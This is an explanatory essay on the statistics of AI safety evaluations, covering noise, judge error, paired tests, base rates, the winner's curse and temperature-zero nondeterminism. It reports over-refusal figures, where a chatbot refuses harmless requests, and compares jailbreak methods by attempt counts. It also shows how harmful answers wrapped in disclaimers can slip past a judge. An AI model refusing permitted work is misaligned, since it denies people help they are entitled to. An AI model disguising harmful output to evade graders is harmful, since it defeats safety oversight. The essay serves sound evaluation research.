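# Crediting safety improvements to a changed component when evaluations are noisy

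## What it means to credit a safety gain to one component

Developers test an AI system's safety by sending it risky requests, grading the answers and reporting the share that are harmful. They also change the system often, one part at a time, such as by adding new instructions, a new filter or a new training step. When the harmful share falls after such a change, they tend to credit the new part. Judging whether they are right is partly a statistical problem, because the harmful share varies between tests even when nothing has changed.

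Suppose a company's safety team rewrites its chatbot's system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation. In the team's tests, 8% of answers were harmful under the old prompt and 5% under the new one. The team credits the new prompt with the improvement and deploys it. In doing so, the team claims that the rate of harmful answers really fell, so another test would also find it lower, and that the new prompt caused the fall rather than some other difference between the two tests.

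Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a harmless-response rate of 96.34% for the bare model and 98.54% on claude.ai, the company's consumer site, where the model runs with a system prompt. Anthropic credits the improvement to the safety instructions in that prompt. The gap is more than ten times either margin of error (±0.16 and ±0.14 points), so it is unlikely to be due to chance. But the bare-model figure combines runs with the model's "thinking" mode on and off, while thinking is always on at claude.ai, so thinking may account for some of the improvement. Refusals of harmless requests also rose, from 0.09% to 0.47%.

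Release decisions can rely on crediting a safety gain to one component. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic acknowledged some regressions in how the model handled conversations about suicide and self-harm, and judged that updates to the claude.ai system prompt had largely addressed them.

### Where chance enters the score

The system under test is the model and its prompts, tools and filters, whose combined safety the team wants to measure. In a component swap, the team replaces one part of the pipeline and intends to keep the rest fixed. The instrument is everything that produces the score. It consists of the test items, the scoring rule and the judge, a language model prompted to grade the chatbot's answers. In multi-turn tests, the instrument also includes an auditor, a language model that plays the user. In Anthropic's multi-turn tests, an older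 model, Claude Opus 4.6, writes the user's messages from a persona and tactics that the company's policy experts specify.

The first source of chance in a score is the choice of test questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions, so another equally good draw would give a different score. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives an example in which one model gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right and another gets 52. Even if each model always gives the same answer to the same question, a new set of 100 questions would typically shift either total by about five, so a lead of two is little evidence that the second model is better.

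The answers themselves vary too. A language model builds its answer by repeatedly choosing at random from likely continuations, so the same request can bring a refusal one time and a harmful answer the next. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing test results, reports that a model's results can differ between two tests by more than the reported gap between two different models. Miller advises against reducing this randomness by lowering the "temperature", the setting that controls it, because doing so changes the behaviour under study and can make the score less precise. In one of his examples, the model's chance of a right answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions. At temperature zero, each chance becomes either 0 or 1, and the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4.

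In a multi-turn test, the auditor's messages are also random draws, and each depends on the chatbot's earlier answers. A small difference in the second turn can therefore make two conversations diverge.

The verdict can also vary, since a judge that grades the same borderline answer twice may call it harmful once and harmless once. Rewording the judge's prompt can change the verdict too. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a trial of two differently worded but equivalent judge prompts on ten questions. The majority preference stayed the same on eight questions for one judge model and on seven for another. Ten questions are too few to estimate how often rewording changes the preference, but the result shows that "the judge" has to mean the model and its prompt together.

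For some components, the training run is another source of noise. A system prompt needs no training, but a reward model has its effect only through training, where it scores outputs so that the trained model learns to produce ones it scores highly. Every run involves random choices, which are fixed by a number called the training seed, and a new seed gives an independent run of the same recipe. A team that swaps its reward model and retrains once is comparing two trained models, each only one of the many that its recipe could have produced.

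No single stage is the largest source of noise in every evaluation. Wang compared many pairs of models and usually found more noise from the sampling of answers than from the choice of questions. *CyclicJudge* (2026) splits the variance of scores between scenarios, generated answers and judges, and finds that differences between judges were the largest source.

### Changing the system and changing the instrument

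A new system prompt immediately changes what the model writes. A new monitor (a model or classifier that flags harmful inputs, outputs or actions while the system runs) may stop some of the model's writing from reaching the user without changing what the model writes. A new reward model has no effect until someone trains with it. In each case, the developer replaces a component of the system under test and hopes the system's behaviour will change.

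Swapping the judge or rewording its prompt changes the measuring instrument, so the score can change even when the behaviour stays the same. If the chatbot team had kept the system prompt and switched to a newer judge, the harmful share could have fallen from 8% to 5% with identical answers. This could happen if the old judge marked refusals as harmful when they went on to give some background on the topic, and the new judge did not.

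No team would knowingly call that a safety gain, but systems and the evaluations used to test them often change at around the same time. By the time of OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* system card (2025), recent models scored almost perfectly on the company's standard set of disallowed requests, and OpenAI had built a harder set to replace it. Anthropic updated its test prompts on violence for its June 2026 system card and warned that scores for older models might differ from those in earlier cards. Claude Opus 4.8's reported rate of refusing harmless requests on claude.ai rose from 0.49% in the June card to 0.55% in the July card, which Anthropic attributes to routine updates of its evaluations. The shift is small, about the size of the stated margins, but it was reported for a model that had already been released.

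The scoring rule can distort a comparison far more. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published comparison of two methods for tricking a model into harmful answers. The two success rates, 31% and 89%, measured different things, because one method got a single attempt per request while the other got 392 and counted as successful if any of them worked. If a request has only a 1% chance of drawing a harmful answer on one attempt, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 392 attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98%.

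For this reason, *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) treats any change to the test scenarios, grading rubric, auditor, judge, sampling settings or number of reruns as creating a new instrument, whose scores should not be compared directly with the old ones. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, 2026) calls for reports that rely on model judges to include an audit trail of the protocol. Without one, an outsider cannot tell which kind of swap took place.

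### Noise, bias and the error bar

Repeating a test many times averages out random noise, which raises the score in some runs and lowers it in others, but it doesn't remove systematic bias, which shifts the score in the same direction every time.

The usual measure of noise is the standard error, which is roughly how far a score typically lies from the score that an unlimited supply of similar items would give. For a share *s* measured on *n* independent items, the standard error is √(*s*(1 − *s*)/*n*), so halving it takes four times as many items. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score. If the test were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical example: with 75 harmful answers to 150 prompts,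 the standard error is about 4 points and the interval runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. The commonly used public sets of harmful prompts hold only 100 to 500 items, and some studies use as few as 40.

A difference between two scores has its own standard error. Researchers call the difference statistically significant, at the customary 5% level, if a gap at least that large would occur less than one time in twenty when there is no real difference. Significance depends on the number of questions as well as the size of the gap. In Miller's hypothetical example, a gap of 2.5 points on a test with 5,000 questions is significant, but a gap of 3.1 points on a test with 164 questions is not. In a real example from Anthropic's June card, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same trained weights, but Anthropic tested Fable 5 with extra safety classifiers running and Mythos 5 without them. Their harmless rates were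 96.94% and 97.09%. That gap is smaller than either score's margin of error, so it doesn't show whether the classifiers helped or hurt. It also doesn't prove that they do nothing, since a test can easily be too small to detect a real effect.

An error bar covers only the sources of noise included in its calculation. *New Report* (February 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), separates performance on the exact questions in a test from performance on all questions like them. Estimates of the second need wider intervals because they include uncertainty from the choice of questions. Two models can therefore differ significantly on the exact questions but not on all questions like them. The chatbot team needs the wider interval because it cares about its future users.

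Error from the judge is harder to deal with. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, points out that adding test items does not reduce the error from using a single judge and a single prompt wording, because every item shares that error. Adding items still narrows the confidence interval, but the interval may be centred on the wrong value.

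The team might reply that it used the same judge before and after the swap, so that any harshness cancels out of the difference. This is partly right. Gautam and colleagues found that reliable judges disagreed mostly about the absolute level of safety, and they argue that much of this disappears when one reports differences between systems. (The auditor's influence, they found, does not cancel in the same way.) But the cancelling works only if the judge makes the same mistakes on both versions. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected score as

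measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where α is the true harmful share, TPR is the fraction of harmful answers that the judge catches, and FPR is the fraction of harmless answers that it wrongly marks as harmful. Say the true share is 5% under both of the chatbot's prompts and the judge catches 90% of harmful answers. If it wrongly flags 3.7% of harmless answers under the old prompt, and only 0.5% under the new one because the refusals are now shorter and plainer, the measured rate drops from 8% to 5%. The chatbot is no safer. Something like this has happened between models: Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which Claude 2.1 had a distinctive safe way of answering that two different judges often mistook for harmful, an error that was rare with other models. A significance test gives no protection here, because the drop is perfectly repeatable.

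### What counts as a repeat, and what counts as surviving it

The easiest repeat is re-judging, in which the team keeps the chatbot's answers and has the judge grade them again. This shows only the randomness in the verdicts or, with a different judge, the effect of changing judges. If the chatbot answers again and the auditor holds new conversations before the judge grades the results, the repeat also captures the noise from sampling. The strongest repeat is retraining with a new seed, then generating and grading new outputs. It applies only to components that act through training. For a reward model, it is the only repeat that tests whether the training recipe is better, rather than just the one model it produced.

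*Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), a paper on training models for contest mathematics, measures variation at the two higher levels. It evaluates the same trained models on the same tests under three sampling seeds and, separately, repeats the training method in three independent runs. Scores varied by about a point or less in both cases. Three runs are very few, though, and safety training may not be equally steady.

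People who say a gain "survived" a repeat can mean one of three things. The weakest is that the new prompt came out ahead again, by any amount. A prompt with no effect would pass that test about half the time. A stricter meaning is that the gain was statistically significant again, which depends heavily on the size of the repeat. The third is that the gain was about as large as before, which for the chatbot means near three points. A repeat can meet one of the last two standards without meeting the other. A very large repeat might find a half-point gain that is statistically significant but too small to matter in practice, and a small repeat might find the full three points without reaching significance.

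No known study has repeated a collection of credited safety swaps and counted how many of the gains recurred. One practical reason is that retraining is expensive. Another is that the swapped parts keep changing. Anthropic notes that its system prompts and classifiers change on a different schedule from its models, and calls its Fable 5 results a snapshot of early June. Evaluation methods also change between releases. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, a forum post, documents this for capability tests; for instance, OpenAI went from 64 sampled answers per question to 8 on a mathematics test between two models. Finally, outsiders often cannot reconstruct what a published rate meant. Chouldechova and colleagues found ambiguous definitions and calculations missing from the released code, and had to run their own experiments because the logged data were not enough.

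Estimating the survival rate therefore requires combining studies that each repeat part of the process and measure different things. Some report the spread of an average score, some the share of published claims that held up, and some a flip rate, which is the share of items on which a repeated measurement gives a different verdict. None of these measures converts directly into the others. For example, if 10% of verdicts flip, half in each direction, the total does not change, but if only 3% flip, all from harmful to harmless, a harmful rate of 8% falls to 5%.

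## What probability theory predicts about credited gains

Probability theory can predict how often gains of a given kind will recur, although no calculation can settle whether a particular gain was real. The prediction depends on how noisy the comparison is, how large the true effects are, and what share of swaps have any effect.

Suppose the chatbot team tested each system prompt on 400 requests, with one answer per request. It counted 32 harmful answers under the old prompt (8%) and 20 under the new one (5%).

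### The variance of a difference

When two measured rates are independent, the variance of their difference is the sum of their variances. Here the sum is 0.08 × 0.92/400 + 0.05 × 0.95/400, and its square root, the standard error of the difference, is 1.74 points. The observed gain of 3 points is therefore 1.72 standard errors, a ratio called *z*. Significance at the 5% level requires a *z* of at least 1.96, so the gain is not significant. If the two prompts were equally safe, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 8% of the time.

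That standard error already covers the choice of requests and the randomness in the answers, because each new request brings a fresh draw of both. It doesn't cover anything that shifts many scores at once, such as a training seed, which affects the model's answers to every request, or an update to the judge, which can make it harsher on a whole batch. Wang similarly notes that averaging over questions reduces the noise from sampling answers, which is independent from one question to the next, but doesn't reduce the noise from training seeds in the same way, because the questions share each seed's effects.

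A simple formula for the variance of the difference keeps these sources apart:

variance = [*p*₀(1 − *p*₀) + *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)]/*N* + 2σ²(run)/*R* + σ²(judge)/*M*

Here *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the harmful rates under the old and new versions, and *N* is the number of requests in each arm of the comparison. *R* is the number of independent runs in each arm, and σ(run) is the standard deviation of the effects that all answers in a run share. *M* is the number of judges whose verdicts the team averages, and σ(judge) measures how much judges differ in their leniency towards the new version relative to the old. A judge's general harshness does not appear because it affects both arms equally.

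Adding requests shrinks only the part divided by *N*. Messing gives a fuller version of this formula, with separate terms for prompt wordings and for interactions between sources. In the safety benchmark he analysed, terms involving the judge made up most of the variance.

Suppose shared run-to-run effects have a standard deviation of 1.5 points in each arm, a figure invented for illustration. With one run per arm, the standard error of the difference rises from 1.74 to 2.74 points, and *z* drops to 1.09. Even unlimited requests would leave a standard error of 2.12 points, so a measured gain of 3 points would still not be significant. Quadrupling the test to 1,600 requests per arm raises *z* only to 1.31, while splitting the original 400 requests per arm across four independent runs raises it to 1.47. If the shared noise comes from training, though, each of those runs requires training another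 model.

The requests counted in *N* also have to be independent. Safety test sets may contain several phrasings of one request, and these tend to succeed or fail together. Miller allowed for this kind of grouping in a reading-comprehension test with many questions per passage, and the standard errors were about three times the naive ones. If the team's 400 requests were 100 requests in four phrasings each, and all four phrasings of a request always produced the same verdict, the standard error of 1.74 points would double.

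### What pairing removes

So far the calculation has treated the two arms as if each had its own 400 requests. If both prompts face the same 400, some requests will be easy to refuse under either prompt and others will be hard under either. The team can remove this shared difficulty by subtracting the scores request by request. The variance of the difference then becomes

[Var(new) + Var(old) − 2 Cov(new, old)]/*N*,

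where the covariance, Cov, is large when the same requests cause trouble in both arms. Miller notes that only shared difficulty contributes to it, since the random part of one answer has no connection with the random part of the other.

Suppose 14 requests drew harmful answers under both prompts, 18 under the old prompt only and 6 under the new prompt only. The totals are still 32 and 20, but the 14 shared failures cancel out in the paired comparison. The standard error falls from 1.74 to 1.22 points and *z* rises to 2.47, so the difference between the same two percentages is now significant. If the failures had overlapped only as much as expected by chance, in one or two requests, pairing would have barely reduced the standard error.

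An overlap this large is plausible. Wang compared many pairs of models and found that the paired standard error is usually close to the standard error of a single model's score, which is between 1.1 and 1.4 points for the chatbot. But his data come from tests of correctness, and he leaves open whether the pattern holds on other kinds of tests.

Averaging several answers per request reduces the randomness in the answers, which pairing does not remove. Wang calculates the combined effect for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming questions, with models that solve about half of them. The gap needed for significance is 11 points in an unpaired comparison, 8 in a paired one, and between 2 and 4 with both pairing and averaging.

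Neither technique reduces noise shared across a whole run. With the invented 1.5 points of run-to-run noise in each arm, the paired standard error is 2.44 points and *z* is 1.23, only slightly higher than the unpaired 1.09. A paired test on one run per arm can therefore produce a narrow interval and a significant result that another run would not reproduce.

### What share of credited swaps are real

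Suppose the new prompt truly lowers the harmful rate by 3 points, and the unpaired comparison has its full standard error of 2.74 points. If the team repeats the whole comparison, the new prompt will come out ahead about 86% of the time. The gain will be significant only about 19% of the time, because significance requires a measured gap of at least 5.4 points. That 19% is the test's power, the probability that it detects an effect of this size.

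The team wants to know the reverse: given a good result, how likely is it that the swap works? The answer also depends on how many swaps work in the first place. If *b* is the share that work, Bayes' rule gives

share of credited swaps that are real = *b* × *w*/[*b* × *w* + (1 − *b*) × *a*],

where *w* is the probability that a working swap earns credit and *a* is the probability that a useless one does.

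Suppose a team tests 1,000 swaps, of which 200 lower the harmful rate by 3 points and 800 do nothing. If the team credits every measured improvement, it credits about 173 of the working swaps and 400 of the useless ones, so about 30% of the credited swaps work. If it credits only improvements that are significant at the two-sided 5% level, it credits about 39 working swaps and 20 useless ones, because a useless swap has a 2.5% chance of a significant result in the favourable direction. About 66% of the credited swaps then work, but the team misses about 161 others that also work.

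If the team then repeats all 59 significant swaps at the same scale, about 74% will come out ahead again, but only about 14% will be significant again. Two thirds of the credited gains are real, so it would be wrong to conclude from the 14% that most were false. A low rate of repeated significance can result from weak tests as much as from false credit.

The 20% was an assumption, and the result is sensitive to it:

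| Share of swaps that work | Real, if every positive difference earns credit | Real, if significance is required (19% power) | Real, if significance is required (80% power) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 13% | 40% | 74% |
| 10% | 16% | 46% | 78% |
| 20% | 30% | 66% | 89% |
| 33% | 46% | 79% | 94% |
| 50% | 63% | 89% | 97% |

No comparable record of success rates is known for safety swaps. The nearest large body of evidence comes from online A/B tests, in which companies randomly assign users to one of two versions of a website or service. In *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022) collected the share of tested ideas that companies believed were true improvements. It was 33% at Microsoft, 15% at its search engine Bing, 10% at Booking.com, Google Ads and Netflix, and 8% for search at Airbnb. They treat these figures as rough because the companies may have counted differently.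 They also found that even the documentation of commercial testing software makes the common mistake of saying that a result significant at the 5% level has a 5% chance of being false. With a 10% success rate and 80% power, 22% of improvements significant at that level are false.

In *False Discovery in A/B Testing*, Berman and Van den Bulte estimated the false share from the results of 2,766 experiments on a commercial platform. They estimated that about 70% of the effects were truly zero, and that between 18% and 25% of the results significant at the 5% level were null. They attribute this false share mainly to the large number of useless ideas and only secondarily to low power. Low power also matters a great deal for the chatbot team. At a base rate of 20%, raising power from 19% to 80% cuts the false share from 34% to 11%.

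The share of credited gains that are false also depends on the test's threshold. *Ranking by Lifts* (2024) reports simulations in which 80% of the ideas did nothing. With a one-sided 5% test and no correction for the number of ideas, up to half of the discoveries were false. Such a test passes twice as many useless ideas as the two-sided rule. With the chatbot's figures, about 41% of the credited gains would be false.

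Safety swaps may succeed more often than these commercial ideas, because a safety team often writes an instruction aimed at the behaviour the test measures, while a website team has to guess what will make strangers click. A base rate of 50% would not be absurd for such instructions. It is harder to defend for a new reward model, whose effect on behaviour is less direct.

Some swaps also make a system less safe. If 20% of swaps lower the harmful rate by 3 points, 20% raise it by 3 points and 60% do nothing, about 35% of the positive differences come from swaps that help and about 6% from swaps that harm. The team will credit those harmful swaps with safety gains.

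### Selection and exaggerated effects

Teams usually try more than one new prompt. Suppose the chatbot team wrote ten, none of which had any effect, tested each once on fresh requests and kept the one with the lowest harmful share. The lowest of ten independent draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations below the centre. With a true rate of 8% and the invented run-to-run noise, one measured rate has a standard deviation of about 2.0 points. The chosen prompt would therefore look, on average, about 3.1 points better than the old one, as large as the gain the team observed. Without run-to-run noise, it would still look 2.1 points better.

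The bias grows slowly with the number of attempts, from 1.16 standard deviations for the best of five to 1.87 for the best of twenty. An outsider who sees only the winning comparison can't correct for the bias without knowing how many variants the team tried. A fresh test of the winner removes it, because the luck that helped the variant win does not carry over to the new test.

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *MUSE* (2025), a paper on experiments with many variants, explains that extreme results are more likely to be selected even when sampling noise produced them. It also cites Lee and Shen's work on large A/B testing programmes, which found that adding up the effects of only the significant experiments can inflate the estimated total. A safety team that summed the measured gains from a year of credited swaps could overestimate its total improvement in the same way.

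Crediting only statistically significant gains selects for overestimates, and the exaggeration is greatest when power is low. With a standard error of 2.74 points, a measured gain must be at least 5.4 points to be significant. A swap whose true effect is 3 points is credited only when a test overstates that effect by at least 80%. Its measured gain averages about 6.9 points across the tests in which it is significant, or 2.3 times the true effect. With 80% power, the average exaggeration is only about 13%.

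*Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) documents an extreme case. An earlier study of 919 visits had reported that changing a website's buttons from square to rounded raised the click-through rate by 55%, a result significant at the 5% level. Kohavi and colleagues repeated the comparison on three other websites with between 1.9 and 2.8 million users each, and measured increases of 0.16%, 0.29% and 0.73%, none of them significant. If the true effect were 2%, the original test would have had about 3% power, and they calculate that a significant result would then exaggerate the effect about 28-fold. Differences between the websites could explain part of the gap, though the researchers doubt that these explain much.

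When power is low enough, even the direction of a significant result becomes unreliable. In the chatbot example, where power is 19%, fewer than 1% of the significant results for a working prompt would be in the wrong direction, but that share approaches one half as power falls towards its minimum.

*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) describes the same kind of exaggeration in routine product A/B tests at Meta. The experiments that teams select for launch often have inflated effect estimates and invalid confidence intervals, particularly at low power. The paper proposes shrinking each estimate, using data from other experiments to judge which effects are plausible. By the same reasoning, a team that credits a safety gain to a swapped component should expect to measure a smaller gain next time, even if the swap works.

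### When the judge makes mistakes

Everything so far has assumed that the verdicts are correct on average. When they are not, the earlier formula for the measured rate applies. Statisticians usually write it with the judge's sensitivity, which is the TPR, and its specificity, the share of harmless answers that it passes (1 − FPR). With θ for the true share of harmful answers, collecting terms gives

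observed rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × θ + (1 − specificity),

and solving for θ gives the inverse:

θ = (observed rate + specificity − 1)/(sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The inverse is known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on medical screening. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to language-model judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* and derive the direction of the error. For a judge with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, the observed rate is too high when the true rate is below 20% and too low when it is above 20%. Rates of harmful output in safety tests are often well below 20%, so such a judge will usually make the system look worse than it is.

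Judge error tends to hide real gains when sensitivity and specificity are the same for both versions. The false alarms then cancel, and judge error multiplies the true difference by (sensitivity + specificity − 1), here 0.75. A true fall from 8% to 5% appears as a fall from 11% to 8.75%, so the gain shrinks from 3 points to 2.25. The extra flags also add noise. Even without run-to-run effects, *z* drops from 1.72 to 1.07, and the team would need about 2.6 times as many requests to make up for it.

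The inverse recovers the difference between two rates more reliably than the rates themselves. Suppose the judge reported 8% under the old prompt and 5% under the new one. The true rates are estimated at 4% and 0% if the judge's specificity is 95%, and at 6.5% and 2.6% if it is 97%. The estimated gain is about 4 points either way, but the true rate under the new prompt could be zero or well above it.

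This reassurance no longer holds if the judge's errors change with the swap. In the earlier example the false alarms changed, but a change in missed harmful answers can also create a false gain. Suppose that under both prompts the true harmful rate is 6.7% and the judge's specificity is 95%. Under the old prompt, the judge catches 80% of the harmful answers. Under the new one, harmful answers include warnings and polite disclaimers, and the judge catches only 60%. The observed rate falls from 10% to 8.7%, so the team sees a gain of 1.3 points even though the true rate hasn't changed. The judge's overall accuracy falls only from 94.0% to 92.7%, so a routine accuracy check might not reveal the problem.

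Subtracting the formula for the old version from the formula for the new one shows which errors matter most:

change in observed rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × change in θ + θ × change in sensitivity − (1 − θ) × change in specificity.

The first product uses the old version's sensitivity and specificity, and θ in the other two is the new version's rate. When 5% of answers are harmful, a one-point change in specificity changes the observed rate 19 times as much as a one-point change in sensitivity. So if a system is already fairly safe, it can look substantially safer just because the judge flags harmless answers slightly less often.

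Epidemiologists call this problem differential misclassification and have studied it since the 1950s. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) applies their result to language-model evaluation, showing that the bias in a comparison depends on how the judge's signed error (false alarms minus misses) differs between the groups. Pooled accuracy does not measure this difference. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives an example in which the judge looks for good answers instead of harmful ones. The new version raises the true share of good answers by 2 points, to 65%, but the judge is 3 points less likely to recognise a good answer from the new version, so the measured share falls by 0.25 points.

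Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found reversals of this kind in real data. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered questions with known answers, and a larger model, Mistral Large, judged their responses. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the judge's verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. In mathematics, Gemma was 0.3 points more accurate, but the verdicts put it 4.6 points behind. Both false deficits were statistically significant. A second judge model produced similar errors.

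Two models probably differ more in style than one model does under two system prompts, so these reversals may overstate the risk for a prompt swap. But a safety prompt is often meant to change how the model refuses, and safety judges are most likely to disagree about borderline refusals.

The inverse formula does not correct such a comparison if the team applies the same sensitivity and specificity to both versions. It divides both the false difference and any true one by 0.75, so the false gain of 1.3 points becomes 1.8. In Fiedler's biology comparison, correcting both models with shared error rates widened the false deficit from 12.7 points to 33. Using separate error rates for each version avoids this bias, but it requires human labels for both, and uncertainty in those rates widens the interval. With separate rates, Fiedler's biology estimate had an interval from −63.5 to +52.8 points.

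The inverse also fails when the judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges that check deployed transaction agents, considers this case. If specificity is perfect, the formula returns a true rate of zero whatever sensitivity one enters, even though the judge may have missed every failure. Without independent human labels, a reported rate of 0% puts no upper limit on the true rate. A swap that brings the harmful score down to zero may have removed the harmful answers, or changed them into a form that the judge does not detect.

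## Repeat runs with nothing changed

A team can measure the noise in its evaluation by running the same test twice on the same system. Any difference between the two scores comes from chance, and its size helps show whether a credited gain, such as the chatbot team's 3 points, is larger than chance alone would likely produce. The repeat that takes the fewest resources is re-judging, which means scoring the same responses again.

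### Grading the same answers again

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) did this on a large scale, testing general answer quality instead of safety. Ten models answered each prompt once. Judge models then compared each stored answer with a fixed reference answer and either picked the better one or declared a tie. Each judge repeated every comparison ten times, with its version held constant and the temperature at zero, a setting at which a model should always choose its most likely next word. Many teams assume that these two precautions make verdicts repeatable.

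All four judges still changed some of their verdicts. Ayyagari's flip rate is the share of pairs of runs that disagree about a comparison, averaged over all comparisons:

| Judge | Flip rate, Arena-Hard (500 prompts) | Flip rate, AlpacaEval 2 (805 prompts) | Least stable top group on Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (main judge) | 4.9% | 5.3% | None changed |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | Top five, different in 36–56% of run pairs |
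| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.2% | 9.7% | Top three, different in 51–62% of run pairs |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.6% | Not completed | Top five, different in 53% of run pairs |

The disagreements behind this average were concentrated in some of the items. On Arena-Hard, Gemini gave the same verdict all ten times in 87.5% of comparisons. In the other 12.5%, about 40% of run pairs disagreed. A single dissenting verdict out of ten would give 20% and an even split would give 56%, which suggests that many of these verdicts were not far from a coin toss. Among items with any disagreement, the rate was between 34% and 40% for every judge. The judges differed mainly in how many items had any disagreement. The true flip rates may be higher, because Ayyagari could not rule out that the cloud platform sometimes returned a stored verdict instead of computing a new one.

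*The Coin Flip Judge?* used 29 pairs of deliberately well-matched answers, and two small OpenAI models judged each pair 50 times at temperature 1.0. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a pair went against the majority. The median was only 4% for one judge and 6% for the other, because many pairs rarely or never flipped while about a quarter flipped more than 20% of the time. The experiment also shuffled the order of the two answers, so some of these flips may reflect a preference for whichever answer came first.

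The two studies define a flip differently. Suppose a judge grades one answer ten times and calls it harmful eight times. Ayyagari's measure gives a flip rate of 36%, because 16 of the 45 pairs of runs disagree. *The Coin Flip Judge?* uses the share of minority verdicts, which is 20%. Other researchers count the items whose verdict changed at least once, which would include this one. That count can rise but never fall as repeats are added.

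Safety judges can also give different verdicts when nothing has changed. In *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, Tamba (2026) examined aisev, an open-source safety-testing program from Japan's AI Safety Institute. The program didn't specify a temperature for its judge, so the provider silently applied its default of 1.0. On some borderline items, up to about half of the verdicts disagreed over 20 identical runs. Tamba then made 690 calls across two providers and several settings. Even when Tamba set the judge to always choose the most likely word, one or two of seven borderline items still switched between pass and fail. Seven hand-picked items aren't enough to estimate how common such flips are in a whole test, but a team using this program could have mistaken the effect of a default setting for a change in safety.

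*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) gives a broader estimate, based on repeated responses to harmful requests. Some models repeated a response character for character, so any difference between the verdicts on those copies had to come from the judge. The judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku at its default temperature of 1.0, gave different verdicts on 0.44% of identical pairs from Llama 3.1 8B and 3.61% of those from Qwen 2.5 7B, about eight times the rate. A team that measures its judge's noise on the old system therefore can't assume that the figure will hold for the new one.

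Lowering the judge's temperature makes its repeat scores vary less. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026), a paper on models' tendency to flatter users, had a judge score 30 responses five times at each of three temperatures. The typical standard deviation of the five scores fell from 1.01 at temperature 1.0 to 0.59 at 0.5 and 0.07 at zero. The average scores ranked the responses about equally well at all three temperatures, but the ranking was easy to preserve because the responses came from three widely separated levels of flattery.

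### Why temperature zero does not guarantee identical output

A language model computes a score for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. At temperature zero, it picks the token with the highest score. This would produce the same text every time if the scores stayed exactly the same, but the hardware and software that run the model can change the scores slightly between runs.

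Computers store numbers to a limited precision and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can affect the total. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then rounds 100.8 to 101. Each token's score depends on a very large number of additions, which are much more precise but have the same kind of rounding error.

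To save time, a server processes requests from many users together in a batch. The size of the batch affects how the chip divides up the sums, which can change the order of the additions, so the same request may get slightly different scores at busy and quiet times. tianpan.co's *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026), an engineering blog post, discusses software whose results don't depend on the batch, but notes that hosted services don't usually offer it.

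Routing may add to the differences between runs. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", in which only a few parts of the network process each token, and in some systems the choice of parts depends on the other requests in the batch. A provider may also send two identical requests to different machines, whose chips do the arithmetic slightly differently.

These differences are tiny, and they usually have no effect because the leading token is well ahead. When two tokens are almost tied, however, a rounding error can change which one the model picks. Each later token depends on the earlier ones, so a single change can alter the rest of the answer. This has many chances to happen when a judge writes a few hundred tokens of reasoning before its verdict.

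Ayyagari treats batching, rounding and routing as likely causes of variation between identical runs, but did not test them separately. Routing isn't necessary, because Larsen found variation in small open models that are not mixtures of experts, run with software that processed requests in batches. At temperature zero, Llama 3.1 8B gave the same response all five times for 73% of requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B for only 18%. Larsen thinks rounding in the batched calculations is the probable explanation.

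Some models no longer accept a temperature of zero. Tamba reports that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 do not accept a temperature setting. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) had to omit the setting for Kimi K2.6, which rejects zero. A team that uses such a model as its judge has to measure the noise and average it out.

A repeat run on a hosted model may also not be a true repeat. Providers let customers request a model by a general name such as "latest", and according to tianpan.co, the provider can attach that name to new weights, a different system prompt or another safety filter. Any resulting change in scores would come from that switch rather than from random noise, so more repeats would not average it out.

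### When judge noise averages out

Random flips in individual verdicts partly cancel in a total. The size of what remains follows from Ayyagari's kind of flip rate. If a judge calls an answer harmful with probability *p*, two gradings disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). This is also the variance of the difference between the two verdicts, if harmful counts as 1 and harmless as 0. When flips on different items are independent, averaging over *N* items gives

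standard deviation of the difference between two gradings = √(*d*/*N*),

where *d* is the flip rate. The same formula gives the judge's contribution to a comparison of two systems, if the flip rate is *d* for both.

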